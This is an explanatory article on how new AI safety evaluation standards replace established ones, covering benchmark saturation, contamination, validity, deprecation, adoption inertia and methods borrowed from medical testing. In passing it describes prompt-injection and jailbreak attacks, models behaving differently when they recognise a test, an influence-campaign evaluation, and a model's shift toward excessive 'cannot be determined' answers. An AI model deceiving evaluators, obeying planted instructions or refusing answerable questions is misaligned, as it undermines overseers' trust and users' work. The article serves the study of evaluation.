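# How new AI safety evaluation standards come to be trusted over established ones

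## What is a safety evaluation standard, and what does trusting one involve?

An AI safety evaluation standard is a shared way of judging how safe an AI system is. It may be a set of test questions, a procedure for provoking bad behaviour, or a rulebook for outside inspectors. AI developers use these standards to decide whether to release a model, businesses to choose an AI product, and regulators to check whether a company has met its legal duties. Over time, models become too advanced for a standard, or researchers find that it never measured quite what people thought, and somebody proposes a replacement. The established measure is the standard that people already use and compare results on, and the successor is the newer one proposed to replace it.

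### Three kinds of standard

The most familiar kind of safety evaluation standard is the benchmark suite. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and a suite bundles several together. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset and a metric "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework" for comparing methods. Under this definition, even a test with good questions isn't a benchmark until other researchers use it.

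AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a current example of a safety evaluation standard. A group of evaluator models judges a system's replies to prompts that cover a list of hazards, and MLCommons publishes an overall safety grade and a grade for each hazard. The grades don't apply far beyond the test conditions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under standard use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

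In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, adjusting their approach according to how it responds. The drafters of a proposed specification at ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, call this "adversarial and dynamic" and distinguish it from benchmarking, which needs a target fixed in advance to score against. They regard the two methods as complementary and describe current practice as fragmented.

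A red-team protocol is a written procedure that others can repeat. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, carries out such a procedure in software. It starts from a short written scenario, called a seed. There are more than 170 seeds, according to the tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. One AI model, the auditor, uses a seed to invent a user, write instructions for the model being tested (the target), and hold a conversation with it of up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, including unprompted flattery of the user and signs that the target has recognized the conversation as a test. The judge explains each score in writing and cites particular messages. The person running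 Petri gets transcripts and a set of scores, whereas AILuminate produces grades.

An audit standard sets out what an outside assessor must examine, with what access and independence, and how to report the results. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools. It covers far more than a model's answers. According to the audit firm Sensiba, an accredited auditor must review material that includes production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Schellman, another audit firm, describes three steps. First, AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, helps the company close gaps in its policies and engineering. AIUC then tests the agent for faults such as data leaks, unsafe actions and obedience to malicious instructions planted in its input. Finally, the auditor judges whether the evidence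 conforms to the standard, which decides whether a certificate is issued. The two firms' pages describe the procedure fairly well, but because both firms sell this service, the pages are poor evidence of how much a certificate is worth.

### Who uses the result

A developer has to decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess whether the model has dangerous capabilities and then assess the mitigations. Outside assessors can confirm or supplement either stage. To make the decision, the developer mostly needs to know the worst that someone determined to misuse the model could do with it.

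The deployer, the company that uses the system, has to decide whether to buy it and what to let it do. A bank that adds an agent to its customer service needs to know specifically whether that agent, connected to the bank's account records, will leak them. BSI, the British standards body that carries out part of the AIUC-1 audit, markets the certification to such buyers on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which refers to "real-world enterprise deployment".

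Regulators have to decide whether a company has complied, and their requirements tend to concern the quality of the evidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result isn't due to how the evaluator happened to run the test), external validity (the result holds in conditions outside the test) and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. A developer could in principle meet these requirements with many different tests.

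### Reporting, reliance and recognition

People who call a standard "trusted" may mean any of three things: that developers report results on it; that someone relies on it, so that a different result would have changed their decision; or that the law recognises it, so that a good result counts as evidence of compliance.

A safety benchmark can be widely reported without influencing decisions or having legal standing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a benchmark called HarmCheck consists of 1,000 requests for dangerous help and scores a model by the share it refuses. Every large developer publishes its models' HarmCheck scores at launch. At one developer, the release committee bases its decision on a month of expert red-teaming, and would have released the model whether it scored 94% or 98%. A hospital that licenses the model never asks for the score because its lawyers want an audit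 certificate. No statute, code or regulator's guidance mentions HarmCheck.

Reliance is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. Anthropic states that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Regular use by people whose job is to inform decisions is stronger evidence of reliance than a score in a launch table, but it does not establish that a Petri score ever delayed a release. A developer may also hold a model back because of a private test whose results it never publishes.

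### Saturation, contamination, reliability and construct validity

A test is saturated when most systems score near the top, so their scores no longer distinguish them. If five models score between 98% and 99% on a refusal test, a buyer can't use those scores to pick the safest.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on this. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce on a test with n questions:

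SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best scores is small relative to the standard error, and near 0 when it is large. The standard error formula divides by √n instead of the textbook n, which keeps very large tests from dominating the comparison. On a test of 2,500 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points and the index is 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With the textbook formula, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index practically zero.

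So the choice matters. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same switch across their sample, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band. Their headline count, 29 of 60 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, is therefore uncertain, while the ordering from least to most saturated looks more reliable. The sample also leans towards knowledge, reasoning and coding, so applying the results to safety tests is partly guesswork. Saturation can also be good news, because if a test is valid and every model passes, the problem may be solved.

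Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a developer's crawler collects the 500 prompts of a refusal test from a public website. The developer's next model could then refuse all 500 prompts but comply when someone rewords them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private. Privacy may do less against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a difference.

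Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or when a different scorer applies it. An AI judge is unreliable if it gives a transcript 3 out of 10 for deception on Monday and gives the same transcript 7 on Tuesday. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Benchmark authors have often skipped basic statistics. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, reports that only 16% of those benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reliability is also not enough by itself, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave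 out much of what it should cover.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. For example, BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly.

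*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked for this kind of confusion by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The ranking from BBQ's accuracy score was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model, so a buyer may mistake a reasoning score for a fairness score.

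Beyond BBQ, benchmarks labelled "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" often agreed only weakly with others under the same label, and some pairs ranked models in opposite orders. In the subset that Desai and colleagues used to study scoring formats, the use of an AI judge predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. A word like "bias" may cover several separate things, so they do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Even so, someone who chooses a test by its label can't assume that another test with the same label would rank models similarly.

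### From design to deprecation

A measure begins when someone decides what to test and writes the items and the scoring rule. It then needs working code and documentation before anyone else can use it. Stanford HAI divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. Its researchers scored 24 benchmarks and found most were strongest at design and weakest at implementation, which includes whether the evaluation script is available. They set no criteria for retirement because a benchmark still in use can't be graded on it.

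If other groups take the measure up, results accumulate and can be compared across models and years. Over the same period, the measure becomes less useful as developers tune their models towards the test, questions leak, and readers find mistakes. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025), a primer for policymakers, cites a check that found wrong or unsupportable answers in about 30% of the biology and chemistry items in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of graduate-level questions. Age plays some part in the decline, though perhaps less than one would expect. Akhtar and colleagues classed 43% of benchmarks under two years old as already saturated, against 55% of those over five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant.

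Maintenance can slow this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published three months after the original, added 70 scenarios. It also made the tests more realistic, because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and may then behave differently (a problem known as evaluation awareness). Version 3.0 followed in May 2026 with an add-on that uses the instructions and surrounding software of a real deployment. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic passed development to an independent nonprofit at the same time, so that others would see the results as neutral. However, scores from before and after each such revision are not strictly comparable.

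The last stage is deprecation, a public statement that people should stop using a measure, entirely or for some purposes. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes grounds for deprecation that include saturation, contamination, labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter. If the fault can be fixed, the paper favours partial deprecation, which means correcting the labels or removing the leaked items and issuing a new numbered version. If the task is obsolete, it usually favours full deprecation. The notice should explain how to read past results and name an alternative if one exists. If the original makers have moved on, a government body or industry panel could issue the notice. These are proposals, which the paper illustrates with partly fictional notices for the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

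Users have had years to find an established measure's wrong answers and leaked questions, and can make some allowance for them. A new measure may look cleaner only because fewer people have examined it. In other fields, one would check a new instrument against a trusted old one, but Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have passed a validity check of their own. When the old and new measures disagree, either could be wrong, and whoever has to approve a release, a purchase or a compliance filing must still choose which to rely on.

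## Why do established measures stay in use after their faults are known?

Developers often keep reporting an old measure after publicly acknowledging its faults. Anthropic did this with Agent Red Teaming (ART), a test of resistance to prompt injection that the security company Gray Swan developed with the UK's AI Security Institute. Prompt injection attacks hide malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while it works, such as an email or web page. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic announced that it was deprecating ART as its main benchmark for comparing models on prompt injection because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. It still included the ART results "to be consistent with previous system cards".

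### Past results and working tools

One good reason to keep an established measure is that its scores can be compared with those of earlier models and competitors. A safety score is hard to interpret without that comparison, and a new test starts with no past scores. The developer can run older models on the new test, but the results aren't always comparable. To build ART's successor, Gray Swan and its partners held a competition in which red-teamers attacked a set of current models, then kept 1,130 of the attacks that worked on several of them. The set included Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not Claude Sonnet 5, so Anthropic warns that the two models' scores on the new benchmark are not directly comparable.

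Even small changes to a test can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. When Anthropic changed how its test of political even-handedness grades oddly formatted replies, the scores of earlier models shifted slightly. Anthropic had not run Claude Fable 5 on the new version, so it left that model out of the chart. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that changing a benchmark can also invalidate a company's earlier claims and complicate its public messaging.

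A test in regular use also comes with working scripts, a debugged grader, and staff who know what an odd score usually means. A replacement needs all of this again, and tests of agents need continuing repair as well. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper about the agent test Terminal-Bench, describes a "benchmark maintenance debt", a backlog of defects that must be fixed if scores are to stay meaningful. Software packages and websites change after a test's release, and tasks then fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Freezing the environment prevents this but makes the test less realistic. The Terminal-Bench project instead audited and repaired its tasks and released a corrected version, 2.1. Few teams can expect to do the same for every test they adopt.

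### Excess inertia

Much of a test's value comes from other people using it, and wide use also gives it standing. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose important benchmarks to audit by taking those cited in the release reports of at least two of five developers. This is a sensible way to find tests that matter, but a poor guide to which are sound. For example, San Joaquin and colleagues cite a 2024 check of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, that found errors in about 6.5% of its questions and in 57% of the virology questions analysed. MMLU was still used in seven of the eleven commercial model releases that Desai and colleagues list between April 2025 and March 2026.

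Economists have studied the same problem in technical standards. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) examines whether the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one is available, which it calls "excess inertia".

Suppose three developers all use an old safety test. The old test is worth 3 to each of them, and a new one is worth 5. Either test is worth 2 more to a developer for every other developer who uses it, because developers who use the same test can compare their results.

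| Developers on the new test | Value to each developer on the old test | Value to each developer on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | – | 9 |

All three would prefer 9 to 7. But a developer who moves alone drops from 7 to 5, so nobody wants to move first.

Developers can escape this deadlock if everyone knows what everyone else wants. Once developer A has moved, developer B gets 5 by staying with C and 7 by joining A, so B moves. C would then get only 3 on the old test, so C moves as well. A can foresee this, accept a short drop to 5, and end up with 9. Farrell and Saloner showed that an industry with complete information and identical preferences doesn't get trapped on an old standard.

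The problem arises when A doesn't know how much B and C value the new test. They might privately value it at only 1, perhaps because their models do badly on it. Joining A would give either of them 3 instead of 5, so both would stay, and A would be left with 5. If A thinks the others will follow with probability *p*, moving first is worth 9*p* + 5(1 − *p*), ignoring the short drop along the way. That beats the 7 from staying only if *p* is above one half. If new tooling lowers A's payoff by another 1, *p* has to be above three quarters. In that case, three developers who all favour the new test can all stay on the old one if each is only 60% sure that the others will follow.

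Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that when a transition has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary burden of incompatibility. They also described the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which a new standard leaves users of the old one stranded, like the developer left with 3 in the table.

Something like this may be happening to smaller AI developers. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. Indian models have their strongest results on those two benchmarks, so their makers can no longer compare these results with the newest frontier models' scores.

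### What breaks the deadlock, and where the model fits badly

If the three developers agree on a date to switch, they go from 7 to 9 together. The agreement needs little enforcement, since a developer who stayed behind would get only 3. A dominant user can have a similar effect. If everyone wants results comparable with those of one company or government institute, they have good reason to follow it to the new test. A regulator can also mandate the new test, which works even on developers who would rather not switch, but a mandate could just as effectively force them to use a bad test.

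Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, give a similar list for technology in general: decentralised adoption, negotiation in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several standards at once. The replacement of ART had elements of both negotiation and leadership. Gray Swan, Anthropic, the UK institute, its American counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and other model developers built the successor together, so several likely users had a stake in it before anyone switched. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) cites the new benchmark in its summary of prompt-injection results.

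The model fits AI evaluation worst when it comes to using several standards at once. A developer can run two tests on the same AI system in the same week and publish both results. This keeps the old comparisons and adds the new information, and it takes only some extra computing and staff time. OpenAI did this in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) with tests of whether a model produces forbidden content. It wrote that its standard set had become too saturated to give a useful signal, but it still published those results beside results from a harder set of long conversations resembling real use, and said it planned to stop publishing the old set. The system card for GPT-5.1 reported the harder set and gave the saturation of the old one as the reason.

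OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement, because both sets were its own and it was mainly comparing new models with its own earlier ones. In the example's terms, the extra 2 for each other user didn't apply, and 5 is more than 3. Inertia should therefore be strongest in public tests that outsiders use to compare companies, and weakest in private tests.

The example also assumes that everyone knows the new test is better, which is often disputed in AI safety. It includes only the value to developers, but a hospital or regulator might gain a great deal from a better test and have no say in which one the developers run.

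### Flattering scores

Developers may also like the old test because their models do well on it. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that AI companies have little incentive to retire benchmarks that support claims of superiority. This seems to be a particular problem in safety, where new tests are usually designed to be harder. OpenAI had to explain that lower scores on its new set were expected. A company that switches alone may publish 85% while a competitor still quotes 99% on the old test, and a hurried buyer could easily conclude that the competitor's model is safer.

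It is harder to establish how much developers tune their models for the tests whose scores they publish, or publish only the flattering scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks for which at least one frontier developer had publicly reported a score and on benchmarks for which none had. Either practice should make developers' models look better on the first group. The difference was 0.12 units on the study's capability scale, which was not statistically significant.

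This is only slightly reassuring. A benchmark went into the first group if even one frontier developer reported a score on it, so the comparison could easily miss one company quietly dropping an embarrassing test. The comparison also covered general capabilities, and safety scores may behave differently. Missing scores are inconclusive because, as the assessment of Indian models notes, a developer can leave out a benchmark because of strategy, cost or positioning as well as saturation.

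Comparability looks like the better explanation for the two replacements described above. Anthropic and OpenAI both published results on the old and harder tests at the same time. A company that mainly wanted to use a high score to avoid scrutiny would not have published the harder test's results.

Desai and colleagues mention that another group noticed in 2023 that the bias test BBQ tracked reasoning more than bias, but Anthropic was still using it in September 2026. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, all five Claude models scored between 97.5% and 100% on BBQ's ambiguous questions. Anthropic says it runs BBQ "as with past models". Habit would explain its continued use as well as self-interest would, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which is the reason.

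### Nobody's job

Public benchmarks have no natural retirement date, and usually nobody is responsible for setting one. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers write procedures for revising and retiring a benchmark when they design it. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that no regulation requires anyone to reassess whether benchmarks are still valid, and that makers may resist retiring them to protect their earlier work and reputation.

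Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed or maintained AI safety benchmarks about this. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the five worked in industry at the time and one in academia. Their work covered mental health, bias and toxicity, human well-being, differences in people's values, and evaluation methods.

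The developers were unsure whether others were using their benchmarks as intended, or at all. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether any company or research group had adopted it. Even the two who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with clients lacked feedback on how they were used beyond those clients.

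The five interviewees knew that benchmarks go out of date. They brought up leaked questions and saturation even though the interviewers had tried to keep the discussion to changes in what a concept like "safety" means. Yet only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that AI models would be trained on any prompt soon after he published it, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset and treated the benchmark as ongoing work.

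The other four developers had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. Their reasons were a lack of incentive and the time and money an update would take. The developer who had used Hugging Face had meant to maintain his benchmark, but saw little point without any sign that people were using it. The one who worked on mental health needed new, unseen data, which was hard to get. His original benchmark had taken several rounds of labelling and group discussions among clinical experts, who struggled to agree on what counted as harm. An update would presumably require some of that again.

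The interviewees in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They described constantly changing internal systems that drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. Li and colleagues think that because companies test in private, the makers of public benchmarks get no feedback and have little reason to keep them current. Outdated benchmarks then probably give companies another reason to test in private, although five interviews can't show that.

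The interviews also can't show how common any of this is, so they are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the numbers. "Four out of five" doesn't mean 80% of benchmark developers, because Li and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and social media. They also acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. None of the five said they focused on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and those tests may get more upkeep.

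### Too many possible successors

A larger survey suggests that neglect is common. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, and found that 137 had stale code repositories and 96 had stale Hugging Face datasets. Staleness is a rough indicator of neglect, since a repository may be inactive because the work is finished. But leaked or outdated questions in a stale benchmark are unlikely to have been replaced.

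The catalogue also helps explain why users don't switch to better measures. Only 7 of the 195 benchmarks reached the "Popular" tier, which Solanke reserves for those with clear standing as a community standard or a strong citation record. A developer who wants to leave an established test has many alternatives, but little reason to expect others to adopt the same one.

Suppose all three developers in the earlier example have decided to leave the old test, but there are *k* new ones, each worth 5, and each developer picks one at random. Each of the other two has a 1 in *k* chance of making the same choice, so the average value is 5 + 4/*k*. That is 9 with one new test, 7 with two, which is the same as staying with the old test, and 6 with four. Adding good alternatives can therefore make switching less attractive, unless somebody helps the developers agree on one.

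Tests with the same label can rank models differently, so it is also hard to tell which ones could replace each other. Solanke found that score names are just as unreliable. One benchmark's "safety score" measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another's is an equal-weight score for personalised safety, and a third's is a weighted score for medical safety. Solanke gave many examples but did not count how often the problem occurs across the whole catalogue. The formal assessment behind the tiers covered an earlier set of 176 benchmarks, so the figure of 7 is best treated as approximate.

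For some risks, a test stays in use because nothing is ready to replace it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes a simulated test of whether a model can run a political influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but it means the company is using a test whose high scores it doesn't know how to interpret.

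### The case for keeping an old measure

Some of this inertia is useful, because a long record lets people notice when a model has changed, even if the test is imperfect. On BBQ questions where the text supplies the answer, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.4%, against 88.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic traced almost all of the difference to Sonnet 5 choosing "cannot be determined". Sonnet 5's score was not unusual, since Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 72.1%. Years of running BBQ the same way made the shift towards excessive caution easy to see, regardless of how well the test measures bias.

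A fixed test also limits a developer's freedom to choose a flattering one. Suppose two models are equally safe, and each of five tests puts one of them ahead by chance. If everyone has to report the same test, each developer wins half the time, but a developer that can run all five and choose which to publish will have at least one win 31 times out of 32. Real tests overlap, so the advantage would be smaller, but it grows with the number of tests a developer can plausibly call standard. Replacing tests frequently increases that number, especially if old tests are never formally retired.

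Both arguments support continuing to run an old test and publish the results, but they give much less support to basing decisions on it. Anthropic could use a different benchmark for its main comparison and keep reporting ART in its system card so that readers can check for a decline.

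## What evidence shows that a new measure is better than the one it replaces?

A developer needs some reason to think that a new safety test is better than the old one for a particular decision before basing that decision on it. A test can be good at finding a model's worst behaviour but poor at estimating how often it will occur. The evidence ranges from experts' opinions of the questions to records of what models did after release, and the stronger kinds are scarcer. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

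### Expert review of the items

The easiest check is to have experts read the questions and judge whether the test appears to measure what it should (face validity) and whether it covers all the important parts of the subject (content validity). For instance, clinicians reading a mental-health benchmark might notice that it has no questions about eating disorders, or that an answer marked correct is dangerous.

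Content validity is hard to judge when people disagree about what the test should cover. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they used words like "harmlessness". Experts may also look mainly for risks they already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

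Checklists make expert review more systematic. BetterBench (Reuel et al., 2024), the source of the Stanford HAI scores described earlier, has 46 criteria for building and maintaining a benchmark. A benchmark could meet all of them and still rank models in the wrong order. BBQ would probably pass an expert's reading too, even though its accuracy score behaves more like a reasoning score.

### Agreement between scorers

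To show that a new test is reliable, its makers often report how well their scorers agree. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on adolescent mental health and had an AI evaluator grade the replies. The evaluator's grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose where the expert inferred a meaning that the text didn't state. This weakness is worrying because teenagers may only hint at self-harm.

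Good agreement doesn't show that the scorers are right, and a scorer that ignores the transcript can be perfectly consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records caught). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

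F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

On the old measure, giving the same answer for every record scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a more demanding set of checks for scoring tools when there are no correct labels to compare their scores with. Scores should be stable across reruns and should depend more on the model under test than on the choice of auditor or judge. They should also differ between models of similar capability but different safety, such as one model with and without its safety training. A new measure that fails this last check is useless, but passing it is only modest evidence in the measure's favor,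 because it might detect a large difference and still miss the subtle ones that matter between two commercial models.

### Agreement with related measures

A new test should agree reasonably well with other tests of the same thing, a property called convergent validity. Researchers usually compare the new test with the established measure, but this can make a much better test look bad.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe. The old test catches 70% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The new test catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%, and the two tests' errors are independent. On average, the results are:

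| | Old test flags | Old test passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test flags | 71 (66.5 unsafe) | 69 (28.5 unsafe) | 140 (95 unsafe) |
| New test passes | 89 (3.5 unsafe) | 771 (1.5 unsafe) | 860 (5 unsafe) |
| Total | 160 (70 unsafe) | 840 (30 unsafe) | 1,000 (100 unsafe) |

The developer can't see the numbers in brackets, so it uses the old test as its reference standard, treating that test's verdicts as the truth. The new test then appears to catch only 71 of 160 unsafe conversations, or 44%, and to raise 69 false alarms. In fact, it catches 95 of the 100 conversations that are actually unsafe, and 28 or 29 of the "false alarms" are unsafe conversations that the old test missed.

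Even a perfect test would score only 44% here, because it would flag just the 70 conversations that the old test was right about. An exact copy of the old test, mistakes included, would score 100%. Real tests fall in between, and two tests that use the same AI judge may agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

### Remedies from medical testing

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with the problem of showing that a new test is better than the one it replaces. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) note in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single error-free test.

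If the developer knows the old test's error rates, it can correct for them with algebra. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess tests without a perfect reference, lists seven such methods. In the example, the number of unsafe conversations, *U*, has to satisfy 0.7*U* + 0.1(1,000 − *U*) = 160, so *U* is 100. The old test's 160 flags must then include 70 unsafe conversations and 90 safe ones, and its 840 passes must include 30 unsafe and 810 safe. If the new test catches a share *s* of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones:

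70*s* + 90*f* = 71

30*s* + 810*f* = 69

The solution, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, is correct. But this works only because the errors are independent and the developer knows the 70% and 10% figures, which few users of an AI safety test would know.

A more direct remedy is to have experts judge a random sample of conversations without seeing either test's results. A sample of 200 would contain about 20 unsafe conversations, of which the old test would have caught 14 and the new one 19. Experts also make mistakes. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that an expert panel's judgment can depend on what information the panel sees, whether its members agree, and how much influence "strong personalities" have in meetings.

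Showing the experts only the 158 conversations on which the tests disagree would save them time but bias the estimates. According to the review of diagnostic methods, researchers generally advise against this approach, called discrepancy analysis, for that reason. Even if the experts made no mistakes, the old test would appear to catch 72% of unsafe conversations and the new one 97%, because nobody would check the cases where both tests were wrong. The bias is small here only because the tests' errors are independent; if both tests missed the same 20 coded references to self-harm, the experts would not see them.

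*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff et al., 2026) checked an AI judge against clinicians in an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, employs the lead author. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations blind and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six.

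The judge detected all six of the risky conversations, but the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 54% to 100%. The paper also puts an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which the whole system fails, but most of those conversations contained no risk to respond to. For the risky conversations alone, the same interval means Ash could be failing to offer resources in up to 46% of them. To find 60 risky conversations instead of six, the clinicians would have to read about 6,000 conversations.

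Another option is a composite reference, which combines several imperfect tests under a fixed rule. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (2026), a paper on reporting diagnostic studies, recommends stating the rule and its limitations. The choice of rule can greatly change how accurate the new test appears. Suppose the developer has a second old test with the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' errors are independent. If the developer counts a conversation as unsafe only when both old tests flag it, the new test appears to catch 81% of unsafe conversations. If one flag is enough, the figure is 36%. A developer that picks the rule after seeing the results could therefore choose whichever figure supports the conclusion it wants.

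Latent class models estimate each test's error rates without using any test as the reference. They treat each conversation's true status as unknown and find the error rates that best explain all the tests' verdicts. Two tests aren't enough without further assumptions, because their results provide three independent numbers and there are five unknowns: the share of unsafe conversations and two error rates for each test. If the tests' errors are independent, three tests provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* explains that a model can also allow for related errors, but that all the tests must correspond to the same underlying condition. This requirement is a strong assumption to make about AI safety tests.

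### How well existing safety tests agree

Desai and colleagues had no trusted reference benchmark, so they compared each benchmark with groups of others. They ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by stated purpose into four capability concepts, such as reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose rankings depended too heavily on answer formatting.

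Each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks was compared using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks for the same capability concept than between benchmarks for the same safety concept. The difference was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models don't explain the difference.

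Overall scores can hide differences between individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also used item response models. In the version they chose, the probability that model *m* answers question *i* correctly depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

For each pair of suitable benchmarks, the study fitted two versions of a statistical model, one with a single ability for both benchmarks and one with a separate ability for each. It then used both versions to predict the fifth of the answers that had been held back. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. The average improvement was 0.012 for pairs that shared a capability concept and 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Both improvements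 are small, but they are consistent with the rank correlations.

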